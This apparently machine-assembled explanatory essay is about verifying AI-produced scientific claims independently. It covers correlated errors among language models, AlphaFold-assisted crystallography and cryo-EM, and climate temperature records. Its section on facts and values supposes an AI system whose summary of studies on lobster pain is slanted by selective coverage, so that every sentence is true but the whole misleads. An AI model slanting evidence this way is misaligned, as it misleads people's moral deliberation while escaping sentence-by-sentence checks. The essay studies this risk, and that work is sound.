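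The form of the question also mattered. When Chen's models answered 130 graduate-level science questions by multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. With the options removed, all the models got the same 10 of 79 such questions wrong. Multiple choice gives each model a chance of guessing correctly, so such tests may hide blind spots, and scientists checking a claim don't usually have four options to choose from. However, a panel of five language models graded the free answers, so this measurement also relied on AI.

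More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make may be more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. If this trend continues, a larger share of the remaining errors will get past every AI check as models improve.

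These studies don't show how large the shared part is in science. They test language models on benchmark questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys. They also mostly test whether models can answer a question, not whether they can find a mistake in someone else's work. Systems that predict proteins or weather may share errors more or less often. The 5% in the example is therefore only a plausible order of magnitude for some tasks.

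### Whether rival AI systems can check one another

Competing companies have reasons to expose each other's mistakes, and their models differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the best case for using them as checks. Four models from different developers solved each problem independently, and the majority answer became the panel's verdict. On 500 mathematics problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and the answers they agreed on were right 99.5% of the time. All four gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of the problems.

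That figure is much lower than Chen's 5.2% partly because Chen counted every problem that all the models got wrong, even if their answers differed. Wrong answers that differ are less dangerous than matching ones, because the disagreement gives people a reason to look more closely.

The panel did worse in science. On 198 graduate-level questions, the four models all gave the same wrong answer 3% of the time, and when they agreed, they were right only 77% of the time. Liu found that the models shared a wrong answer when they had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity of heat in the unit that textbooks use by default. In mathematics, wrong answers tend to differ, but a habit that every model has learned from the same literature leads them all to the same wrong answer.

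Choosing a checker that makes different errors is also harder than it looks. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge whether the same claims were true, and read the judgments from signals inside the models rather than from their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the signals were read another way. Each model's own error rate accounted for about half of this share, so a more accurate checker may help more than one from a different company.

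AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. In one test by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment on finding mistakes in finished work, using 30 pieces of AI-written code and documentation with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a rival found 57%. Two reviews by the rival did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the rival's ability rather than its independence. The origin of some of the records is also uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a rival's review is worth having but can miss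 many errors.

People can check very few claims by hand, so hand checks can't remove most errors from a large body of claims. If the person in the made-up example checked one claim in a hundred, the share of errors that nobody catches would fall only from 5.95% to 5.9%. But hand checks can show how common shared errors are, if people choose the claims well. They can also uncover errors that recur. Once somebody notices that every model reports a quantity in the wrong unit, an ordinary computer program can look for the same mistake in thousands of other results.

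### The experimenter's regress

An independent check can go wrong too, and it may be hard to tell whether it has. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) explains that scientists can't tell whether they did an experiment correctly without knowing the correct result, and they can't know the correct result without doing the experiment correctly.

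Collins's best-known example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Weber's supporters could say those detectors weren't good enough, while his critics could say a good detector would find nothing, because the waves reaching the Earth were too weak. Nobody could settle which detectors were good just from their results.

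Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, applies the idea to medical imaging. Suppose a model flags early signs of disease in a scan and the doctors see nothing. The model may have found real disease, or it may be wrong. The doctors' reading can't settle which, because the model is useful only if it sometimes detects signs they miss. Agreement from a second model trained on similar scans doesn't settle it either, since both models may have learned the same false sign.

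Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes medical image-generating models that have added a line resembling a fracture to an image of an unbroken bone. People easily notice when a model draws a hand with six fingers, because they know what hands look like. Researchers often don't know what the right answer looks like, and they have the most trouble spotting errors in the areas they understand least.

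Rathkopf also discusses a filter that discards any output too different from a model's training data. In tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answers, it removed 95% of the invented outputs. But in real research an unusual output may be a discovery, and the filter would discard that too. Telling a discovery from an invented output requires knowledge of the world that the model's output can't provide.

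Scientists can avoid this circularity by calibrating a method on cases whose answers they already know, then using it on similar cases. For the scan, doctors can take a tissue sample or wait to see whether the patient falls ill, neither of which depends on anyone's reading of the image. Data & Society puts more weight on social arrangements such as peer review, reproducibility and shared standards. These help if the people involved have some other way to learn the facts, but reviewers who rely on the same model as the authors would again be checking the model against itself.

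Rathkopf is fairly optimistic that scientists can manage the problem. Developers can build known physical theory into a model's training, and users can screen out doubtful outputs, as they do with AlphaFold 3 and the weather model GenCast. Both methods rely on knowledge people have already tested, so they work less well for claims further from that knowledge.

### When the supplier of facts is also the checker

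Shared errors matter outside science because people base their values partly on facts. Many people think causing avoidable pain is wrong but see nothing wrong with boiling a lobster alive. If they come to believe that lobsters feel pain, they will probably change their minds about boiling them, and some may start to care more about other animals without backbones. Whoever tells them what the evidence shows can therefore change their moral conclusions without arguing about morality.

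A summary can be slanted without containing any false statements. Suppose there are 40 studies on whether lobsters feel pain, 20 on each side, and an AI system writes a summary that describes 15 from one side and three from the other. Every sentence may be true, so someone who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. To notice the slant, they would have to find the studies the summary leaves out. If people can search for studies and check summaries only through the same system, or through others with the same slant, nobody can notice it. The slant doesn't have to be intentional, since a slant in the training data would be enough to cause it.

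Heidari and Mohseni give a related reason for keeping people involved even if the AI is accurate. They argue that communities form their values by deliberating, and compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Slanted facts are a further danger, because people could deliberate fully and still be misled by the supplier's errors.

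Two broader arguments give this some support. Heidari and Mohseni cite *After Science* (2025), in which Evans and Duede observe that AI lets people control nature faster than they understand it. People who can use a result without understanding it are less able to tell when someone has described it misleadingly. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these depend less on human participation. Fact-checking could also stop depending on people. But neither work shows that AI systems are already shifting public values in this way, and the studies of correlated errors measured mistakes on test questions, not slants on disputed subjects.

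Human sources slant facts too. Companies pay for favourable research, newspapers choose what to report, and a government that controls both the press and the statistics office can mislead a whole country without any AI. AI might even reduce the problem by finding studies that a human author preferred not to mention. But the argument from deliberation depends on whether anyone outside the source can test what it supplies, not on whether AI is more biased than people. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing that smoking causes lung cancer, but they couldn't stop epidemiologists from collecting their own data on smokers. Having several AI companies would provide similar protection only if their systems failed in different ways, and measurements so far suggest that their failures differ less than one would expect from the number of companies.

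The extreme case is a machine that does all of science. *Automating science* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at a French biophysics centre, points out that people would at first rely on experts to vouch for such a machine, but after a few decades no human scientists would be left to do so. The post adds that nobody is proposing this much automation.

Even a modest amount of checking by hand could protect public debate, because many disputes depend on a small number of factual claims. Someone who doubted the summary about lobsters would have to find and read 40 studies, which is tedious but possible for one person.

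## Protein structures: testing a prediction against measurement

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists were determining these shapes by experiment long before computers could predict them. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind, dates the first measured structures to the 1950s and notes that a single one may still take months. Such experiments don't require machine learning, so people can check a predicted structure without AI. In practice, though, AlphaFold's predictions are now a usual part of measuring structures, so a new measurement may share some of AlphaFold's errors.

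### From a crystal to a map

Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography, which has six main steps.

1. Biochemists make the protein, often in bacteria, purify it and grow a crystal, in which a vast number of copies line up in a repeating pattern.
2. They put the crystal in a beam of X-rays. The electrons in the crystal scatter the waves, which reinforce each other in some directions and cancel out in others, so a detector records a pattern of separate spots.
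3. They measure the intensity of each spot. Its square root gives the amplitude, or height, of the scattered wave.
4. They find the phase of each wave, which is the position of its crests relative to those of the other waves. The detector doesn't record this.
5. A computer adds up the waves to produce a map of electron density, which is high where there are atoms.
6. They fit a model of the chain into the map and adjust it until the diffraction calculated from the model matches the measured amplitudes.

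The calculation in the fifth step is a Fourier sum, which builds up a shape from waves. Liebschner (2025), in *Molecular Replacement*, gives it in a form equivalent to

*ρ*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (1/*V*) Σ |*F*(*hkl*)| · exp[*iα*(*hkl*)] · exp[−2π*i*(*hx* + *ky* + *lz*)].

Here *ρ* is the electron density at the point (*x*, *y*, *z*), and *V* is the volume of the unit cell, the block that repeats throughout the crystal. The whole numbers *h*, *k* and *l* label a spot, |*F*(*hkl*)| is the amplitude of its wave, and *α*(*hkl*) is its phase. The last factor gives the wave's direction and spacing, and the sum runs over all the spots. The experiment supplies everything on the right-hand side except the phases, and crystallographers call this the phase problem.

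A one-dimensional example shows why the phases matter. Adding the waves cos(2π*x*) and cos(4π*x*) gives a single tall peak of height 2 at *x* = 0, which a crystallographer might read as one heavy atom. Shifting the second wave by half its wavelength changes the sum to cos(2π*x*) − cos(4π*x*), which has two peaks of height 1.1, at about *x* = 0.21 and *x* = 0.79, that look like two lighter atoms. The amplitudes are the same in both cases, so the detector would record identical spots.

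According to International Tables for Crystallography (2006), the phases affect the appearance of the map much more than the amplitudes do. Researchers have demonstrated this by combining the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. The result looks like the photograph that supplied the phases.

### Two ways to get the phases

One solution is to get the phases from a further measurement. The most common method is single-wavelength anomalous diffraction, or SAD. Each spot *hkl* has a partner on the opposite side of the pattern, and the two are normally equally strong. Certain atoms, such as selenium, iodine and mercury, make them slightly unequal. Crystallographers use the differences to locate these few atoms, then use the atoms' positions to work out phases for the whole protein. Most proteins don't contain suitable atoms, so crystallographers have to add them, for example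 by feeding the bacteria an amino acid that contains selenium. The measurements usually leave two possible phases for each spot, and conventional software chooses between them using general facts about crystals, such as the even density of the water between the molecules.

The other solution, molecular replacement, uses phases from a model of a similar molecule. A program tries the model in many orientations and positions and calculates the diffraction that each would produce. Phaser, a widely used program, scores each placement by how probable the observed amplitudes would be if that placement were correct. Combining the phases from the best placement with the measured amplitudes produces a first map. Crystallographers correct the model to fit this map, calculate better phases from the corrected model, and repeat. Liebschner describes molecular replacement as fast, cheap and highly automated.

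Molecular replacement works only if the borrowed model is close to the true structure, typically within one or two ångströms over about half of it. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. The model used to come from a measured structure of a related protein, and crystallographers who had none usually needed to measure the phases. Now they can often use an AlphaFold prediction. They first remove the parts AlphaFold predicted with low confidence and, if necessary, split the rest into domains, which are compact units that AlphaFold may have placed wrongly relative to one another.

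Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, describe a procedure that feeds the improved model from each round of rebuilding back into AlphaFold as a template for the next prediction. They tested it on 215 structures that other scientists had solved by SAD, without using the SAD information. It succeeded for 187 (87%).

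### Einstein from noise

Phases borrowed from a model can make a map look like that model, even where the model is wrong. International Tables for Crystallography describes some bias of this kind as inevitable.

An experiment known as "Einstein from noise" shows how strong such bias can become. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) describes researchers who believe they have many blurred and shifted copies of a photograph of Einstein, but the images contain only random noise. They process the images in three steps.

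1. For each image, they find the shift that makes it match the photograph best.
2. They shift the image by that amount.
3. They average all the shifted images.

Without the matching, the average would fade to a uniform grey as the number of images grew. With it, Einstein's face appears.

To see why, suppose the photograph is a row of 100 pixels, of which only the first is bright. A row of noise then matches it best when shifted so that the noise's brightest pixel comes first. If the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the brightest of 100 pixels averages about 2.5. The average of all the shifted rows is therefore about 2.5 in first place and almost zero everywhere else, which is the original picture.

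Collecting more data doesn't help. For a related alignment problem, Yin and Ling (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* that more observations can make the template's imprint more stable without removing it. A weak real signal may not help much either. Under the conditions they studied, its effect on the expected result shrinks with the square of its strength, so a signal one-tenth as strong has about a hundredth of the effect. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) mentions that this bias played a prominent role in a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule.

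Crystallographers are in a better position than the researchers with the noisy images, because their amplitudes really do come from the protein. But they still need a test that doesn't depend on the borrowed phases. Axel Brünger proposed one in 1992, in *Free R value*. It starts from the ordinary *R* value, which measures how far a model's calculated amplitudes *C* are from the measured amplitudes *A*:

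*R* = Σ|*A* − *C*| / Σ*A*.

If three spots have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gives 90, 65 and 45, then *R* is 20/200, or 0.10. Adjusting the model until it fits the noise in the data can lower *R*, so crystallographers set aside a small share of the spots before they start, never use them for fitting, and calculate a separate value from them, called the free *R*. In the tests by Terwilliger and colleagues, the median free *R* was 0.30 for the successful structures, which is normal for a largely correct but unfinished model. Most of the failures had values above 0.5, a poor placement score, or both.

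Calculating amplitudes from a model requires only the positions and types of its atoms, so the comparison doesn't use the borrowed phases. Even if the model came from AlphaFold, free *R* uses ordinary arithmetic to compare it with measurements that were left out of the fitting. Free *R* can therefore check a structure solved with AI without using AI itself, as long as no trained model processed the measurements.

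However, free *R* is an average over the whole structure, so one misplaced side chain barely changes it. (Side chains are the groups of atoms that branch off the main chain and often do the protein's chemical work.) To find local errors, people have to look at the map, which does contain the borrowed phases. The held-out spots may also not be fully independent of the spots used in the fitting. Weiergräber (2013), in *Bias in Rfree*, a message to a crystallographers' mailing list, discusses crystals that contain several similar copies of a molecule, which makes some held-out spots related to fitted ones. One suggested remedy is to leave those related spots out of the fitting as well.

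### AlphaFold2 against the measurements

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold2's predictions with maps from the 102 crystals, among the 215, that had given the best maps (free *R* values of 0.30 or lower). The team had made the maps with AlphaFold's help but without using the deposited models, the structures that the original experimenters submitted to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for AlphaFold2's predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

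Part of the gap came from predictions that were right locally but were slightly bent or had domains in the wrong places. When the researchers smoothly deformed each prediction towards the deposited model, the average correlation rose to 0.67, still well below 0.86.

They then looked at side chains in the parts that AlphaFold2 predicted with at least moderate confidence. About 20% differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% of the total were clearly incompatible with the measurements. The true error rate is probably between these figures, because the test counted only clear conflicts. The original publications discussed 733 amino acids by name, usually because of their function, and 53 of them (7%) were among the incompatible ones, the same rate as overall.

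Proteins are flexible, so a prediction could differ from a particular crystal and still be right, but this explains only some of the disagreement, not most of it. To allow for flexibility, the researchers compared pairs of measured structures in which the same protein had crystallised in different ways. Only 6% of side chains differed substantially within those pairs, and 2% were incompatible with the other crystal's data.

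AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the distance between the predicted and measured positions of one main-chain atom in each amino acid.

| AlphaFold2's confidence | Median distance | More than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

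The confidence scores are informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But one in ten of the most confident positions was still off by more than the length of a chemical bond. An error of 1 Å hardly matters to a biologist comparing the general shapes of distantly related proteins, but could mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket.

The PDB entry 7vgm is especially useful for judging whether AI-assisted measurements can still reveal AI's mistakes. Its density map came from a procedure that started with AlphaFold's prediction, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The map nevertheless agreed with the deposited model wherever its side chains differed from the predicted ones. At the 32nd amino acid in the chain, for example, the average density was 2.8 at the deposited side-chain atoms and 0.1 at the predicted ones, on a scale where 1 is the typical variation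 in the map. The researchers put the probability that the prediction fitted better at less than one in ten billion.

This is one clear case with fairly detailed data. A poorer crystal gives fewer spots, so the borrowed phases have more influence and similar errors might survive. The sample also favoured AlphaFold2, because the confidence of its predictions was very high for 86% of the amino acids in these proteins, but for only 36% of those in the full set of human proteins. Many of the low-confidence regions probably have no fixed shape to measure.

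The predictions had some advantages over the experimenters' deposited models. Only 0.2% of the predicted side chains were in unusual arrangements, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models, and Terwilliger and colleagues suggest using predictions to propose shapes where a map is unclear. These results are for AlphaFold2. Newer systems have improved on it, particularly for groups of molecules, and the same method of comparison would work just as well for them.

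### Whether to keep measuring phases

Crystallographers now seldom need to measure phases. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, found 408 structures solved by SAD and 10,084 solved by molecular replacement among those deposited between July 2022 and October 2023. They then tested whether molecular replacement could also have solved the SAD structures, leaving out two that contained several artificial or modified amino acids.

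| Method tried on the 406 structures | Number solved |
|---|---|
| Measured structures already in the PDB | 145 (36%) |
| AlphaFold2 models with little or no editing | 356 (about 87%) |
| All forms of molecular replacement tried, including other predictors | 394 (97%) |
| None of them | 12 (3%) |

About 12 of these structures needed measured phases even with predicted models, or roughly one in 900 of all the structures in the period. Up to 261 might have needed them if there had been no predicted models. AlphaFold 3, the next version, came out as Keegan and colleagues were finishing the study, and it readily solved only one of the 12.

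The 12 failures had several causes. Some crystals contained many copies of the molecule or gave blurred data, which would make molecular replacement hard even with a perfect model. Other proteins had few known relatives, so AlphaFold2 had little evolutionary information. Seven of the 12 contained coiled coils, in which spiral sections of the chain wind around each other, compared with 12% of the easily solved structures. Measured phases are therefore still necessary for some of the proteins that AI predicts worst.

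Measuring phases can be useful even when molecular replacement would work. A SAD map doesn't depend on any predictor, so it can reveal an error that a map with borrowed phases might hide. SAD also helps to locate metal ions. But it is usually more expensive and laborious, and free *R* already detects structures that are badly wrong, so it would be hard to justify SAD for every new structure. Laboratories could instead use both methods on a small sample of structures and compare the maps. This would show how often borrowed phases hide errors, and would also keep the equipment and skills in use.

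Old data can serve the same purpose. The archived measurements for the SAD structures that Terwilliger and colleagues used typically included the small differences between partner spots. Anyone who doubted one of those structures could recalculate its phases from the archived data with conventional software, without AI. If nobody recorded usable differences for a structure, the same check would require a new experiment and probably a new crystal.

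### Blind tests of newer systems

CASP, the contest that Ortmann cites as evidence of AlphaFold2's reliability, began in the 1990s. Until then, developers usually tested their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful developers could bias their predictions towards the known answer.

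The rules are meant to prevent predictors from seeing a measured structure before they submit their predictions. For the 2026 round, CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* scheduled the release of amino acid sequences from late April to the end of July, and set a deadline of 31 August for predictions. Experimenters who supplied a structure had to keep it out of papers, preprints, conference materials and public databases until the modelling was over. According to CASP, experimenters had provided about 1,300 targets over the previous sixteen rounds.

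The main problem in predicting the structure of single proteins is close to solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round predictors found the overall fold of every target but still had trouble with irregular regions and with shapes that change when chains come together. AlphaFold 3 was a smaller advance than AlphaFold2. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that it did slightly better than AlphaFold2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold2 generated very many candidates. In the official ranking, AlphaFold 3's server beat AlphaFold2 on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

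The organisers therefore focused the 2026 round on weaknesses. They described complexes of antibodies and their targets as a major failure area for deep learning. They also said that deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and that both approaches failed badly without a similar known structure. The results came out in Rome in November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several predictors in parallel and selects among their results. A ranking does not show how often the best system's predictions were accurate enough to use.

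CASP also cannot provide an error rate for a whole database of predictions, because its proteins are harder than average. The organisers told experimenters that a structure AlphaFold 3 can model well probably isn't hard enough for the contest. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it means the evidence is selected partly by using an AI model. The experimental structures used as answers may also depend partly on AI, since an experimenter could have used a predicted model to get the phases.

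Structures of proteins bound to drugs are a harder test with more practical consequences. The 2024 round included 229 such structures, many from pharmaceutical companies, but *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that they covered only a handful of proteins. CASP's organisers concluded that the predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy.

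In 2026, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reported a larger test, using small molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Experimenters had determined the 489 usable structures after the models' training data ended. AlphaFold 3 and two similar systems, Boltz-2 and Chai-1, each placed more than half of the molecules within 2 Å of their measured positions. But they missed common changes in the protein, such as the opening of a large loop when a molecule binds. A chemist who relied on these predictions could have the drug in roughly the right place but the wrong shape for the pocket. The molecules were new but all bound to the same protein, so the test is weaker evidence of how the systems perform on unfamiliar proteins.

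In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, introduced a system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a benchmark designed to test predictions of unfamiliar protein–drug complexes. The system is proprietary, so outside laboratories can't freely compare it with their own measurements. New test data are easier to get. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports that the OpenBind project has released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, along with an open-source predictor.

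### More predictions than anyone can measure

Scientists deposited a record number of measured structures in the PDB in 2025, more than 20,000, according to the organisation that runs the archive, quoted in CSA Trust's *Milestone*. The organisation credits better microscopes, faster crystallography and AI-driven modelling. Liebschner puts the total number of measured structures at about 234,000.

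Far more structures have been predicted than measured. AlphaFold's database has about 214 million predictions. In May 2026 the Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, released an atlas of 1.1 billion structures predicted by its ESMFold2 model (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Measuring that many structures at the 2025 rate would take about 55,000 years. Measuring that many different proteins would take even longer, because many deposits show the same protein again with a different molecule attached.

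Many proteins in the atlas also differ from those scientists have studied. Most of its sequences come from DNA researchers collected from soil, seawater and other environments, often without knowing which organism it belonged to. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, told Callaway and Naddaf that his biggest question was how well ESMFold2 predicts the structures of proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold wasn't especially good at this.

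People can still check samples. The 300 random tests described earlier would equal only 1.5% of a year's deposits. But the existing archive can't replace a random sample, because scientists measure the proteins that interest them and that they can crystallise or image. Using it could give a misleading error rate for an atlas of obscure microbes.

Testing a single important prediction may not require a complete structure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a study of midnolin, a protein that helps cells break down other proteins. In AlphaFold's prediction, two parts of midnolin appeared to close around a short strand of the protein to be destroyed. The researchers altered or deleted that strand in several proteins, and midnolin no longer bound to them. This tested the predicted binding without determining any structure, although it couldn't confirm the position of each atom.

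### Machine learning in cryo-electron microscopy

Cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, doesn't need crystals, and it has no phase problem because the microscope's lenses form an image. Scientists flash-freeze a protein in water and photograph it with a weak electron beam, since a strong one would destroy it. As *A labeled dataset for AI-based cryo-EM map enhancement* explains, software then aligns thousands of very noisy pictures taken from different angles and combines them into a three-dimensional density map. Machine learning can now help with most stages of this work.

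| Stage | What machine learning can do | What people can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the molecules in the pictures | Pick them out after training on labelled examples | Pick them by hand or use conventional software |
| Improving the map | Reduce noise and sharpen details | Use the original map |
| Fitting the atoms | Supply a predicted structure to start from | Build the chain by hand if the map is detailed enough |
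| Looking for mistakes | Flag parts of the chain in the wrong position | Compare the model with the map piece by piece |

The first stage is difficult because the molecules are faint and the pictures contain ice and other contamination. *A large expert-curated cryo-EM image dataset for machine learning protein particle picking* warns that wrongly picked objects can make the reconstruction fail. They can also produce a convincing but false structure. *Structure from Noise* (2025) describes an experiment in which a conventional program searched pictures of pure noise and picked the patches that looked most like a template. The reconstruction then resembled the template, much as in the Einstein experiment. A program trained on known proteins might similarly favour patches that look like those proteins.

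Scientists can test for part of this problem without AI. In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) replace the fine detail in the pictures with noise and process them again. Any fine detail that still appears in the map must have come from the processing. In principle, this test would also work for software that contains a trained model, because scientists can run it without knowing how the software works. However, Chen and colleagues noted that many scientists were reluctant to use the main safeguards against this kind of error because those safeguards led to less impressive estimates of a map's resolution.

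It is hard to say exactly how much cryo-EM depends on machine learning. Kovalevskiy and colleagues counted about 850 PDB entries up to January 2023 associated with a paper using AlphaFold, and over 60% of them came from cryo-EM. That count is old and leaves out other kinds of machine learning. The dependence also varies with map quality. If a map shows details smaller than about 3.5 Å, people can usually trace the protein chain themselves, and a prediction mainly saves time.

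Researchers used AlphaFold to model most of the nuclear pore complex, an enormous assembly that controls traffic in and out of the cell nucleus. Their experimental maps had a resolution of only 12 to 23 Å, too coarse to show individual atoms. The maps could confirm where each protein sits, but the atomic detail came from the predictions. Checking that detail without AI would require separate measurements of the individual proteins.

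AI can also correct people's mistakes. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a deposited cryo-EM structure in which part of the chain appears to be shifted along the map, so amino acids are placed where their neighbours should be. A machine-learning tool flagged the error, and a model rebuilt with AlphaFold's guidance agreed well with the measured density. Anyone can check this correction by comparing both versions with the original map.

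In another case, researchers studying a system that carries fats into mycobacteria saw an unknown protein in their map. They traced its rough shape, searched AlphaFold's database for a match, and identified LucB as a candidate. They then tested this match in the laboratory and found that LucB stayed attached to the rest of the system during purification.

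## Climate projections: checking claims about a future nobody can measure yet

Nobody can yet check a temperature projection for 2100 by measurement, as a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure. People can still check much of climate science, because only one of its three claims about warming is about the future.

| Claim | How people can check it without AI | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
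| The planet has warmed | Average thermometer readings from many places | Early records have large gaps, especially near the poles |
| Greenhouse gases caused much of the warming | Measure how the gases absorb heat, and compare the pattern of warming with the patterns that other causes would produce | Nobody can observe the same century without the emissions |
| The planet will warm by a certain amount | Calculate the response to a given rise in carbon dioxide (CO2), and see how earlier calculations turned out | Clouds are difficult to calculate, and the answer takes decades to arrive |

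### Averaging thermometers by hand

In 1938 the amateur climatologist Guy Stewart Callendar was the first to show that the Earth's land surface was warming. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) recounts that he used readings from just 147 weather stations and worked without a computer. Hawkins puts the warming Callendar found at about 0.3 °C over the previous 50 years.

Anyone can repeat the calculation in three steps.

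1. For each station, subtract its average temperature over a fixed period from each year's reading. Callendar's graph used 1901 to 1930.
2. Average these differences within each region.
3. Average the regions in proportion to their area.

The first step matters because stations open and close. Suppose a valley station warms from 12.0 to 12.4 °C and a mountain station warms from 2.0 to 2.4 °C, but the mountain station closes just before the last reading. The average of the raw temperatures jumps from 7.0 to 12.4 °C. The average of the differences rises by 0.4 °C, which matches the warming at both stations.

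Hawkins and Jones compared Callendar's figures with CRUTEM4, a modern record that uses more than 200 stations for 1880 and more than 2,000 for 1935. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.92 for the longer series that Callendar published in 1961. The modern record varies more from year to year than his first series, and nobody has explained why. Callendar's average covered only land between 60°S and 60°N because, according to Climate Lab Book, he had little or no data from the polar regions or the oceans.

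This small number of stations was enough because neighbouring places tend to have warm and cold years together. Hawkins and Jones cite an estimate that about 50 well-spaced locations can give a reliable annual average for a very large area. One person could therefore check the claim with a spreadsheet and public archives.

That person would still depend on the people who took the readings. Callendar found his in the Smithsonian Institution's *World Weather Records*, according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*. The American Institute of Physics says meteorologists had spent many hours agreeing on standards that made readings from different countries comparable. The modern record probably includes many of the same readings, so its agreement with Callendar tests his arithmetic and choice of stations better than it tests the thermometers.

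Callendar tested whether city growth had distorted the readings, since cities are warmer than the countryside. He separated urban from rural stations and found that city growth had not caused the rise. His samples were small, but later studies also found that the effect on global temperatures is small. Compo, Sardeshmukh and colleagues (2013) made a more independent check in *Independent confirmation of global land warming without the use of station temperatures*. They inferred air temperatures from barometer readings, sea temperatures and sea ice instead of land thermometers, and found similar warming.

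Machine learning plays only a minor role in this work. The US agency NOAA, for example, now uses a neural network to fill gaps in its record of land temperatures. Anyone who distrusts the network can leave the gaps empty and average the readings that exist.

### Finding the cause

Callendar also calculated that the extra CO2 should have caused about 0.03 °C of warming per decade, while his thermometers showed 0.06 °C. He concluded that burning fossil fuels had contributed significantly to the warming. Other scientists largely dismissed this until better measurements of how CO2 absorbs infrared radiation became available in the 1940s and 1950s.

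Some of their caution was reasonable. Hawkins and Jones think the warming of the early twentieth century probably had several causes, including natural fluctuation, changes in the sun and recovery from large volcanic eruptions. They call Callendar slightly fortunate, because these natural causes made the warming easier to detect. Warming that roughly fits one cause may also fit a mixture of others.

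The pattern of warming is more informative. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, but extra CO2 warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. The stratosphere cools because the added CO2 there radiates more heat to space. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had calculated this effect by 1975, before satellites began continuously measuring the stratosphere's temperature. Those measurements have since shown cooling. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, so scientists have to separate the two effects. The test needs only balloon thermometers, satellite instruments and conventional software.

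The pattern of warming alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so scientists run a physical climate model twice, once with the historical emissions and once without them, and compare the results. Nobody could do this by hand for the whole atmosphere, but the models are conventional programs. Different groups have written their own, so people can compare results between models without AI.

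### Calculating future warming on paper

A simple version of the calculation fits on one line. Radiative forcing is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre (W/m²). For CO2 a standard approximation is

*F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀),

where *C*₀ is the starting concentration, *C* is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. If CO2 doubles, *C*/*C*₀ is 2 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the forcing is about 3.7 W/m². Multiplying by a sensitivity of 0.8 °C per W/m² gives about 3 °C of warming once the oceans have caught up. Because of the logarithm, every further doubling adds the same amount, so four times the CO2 gives about 6 °C.

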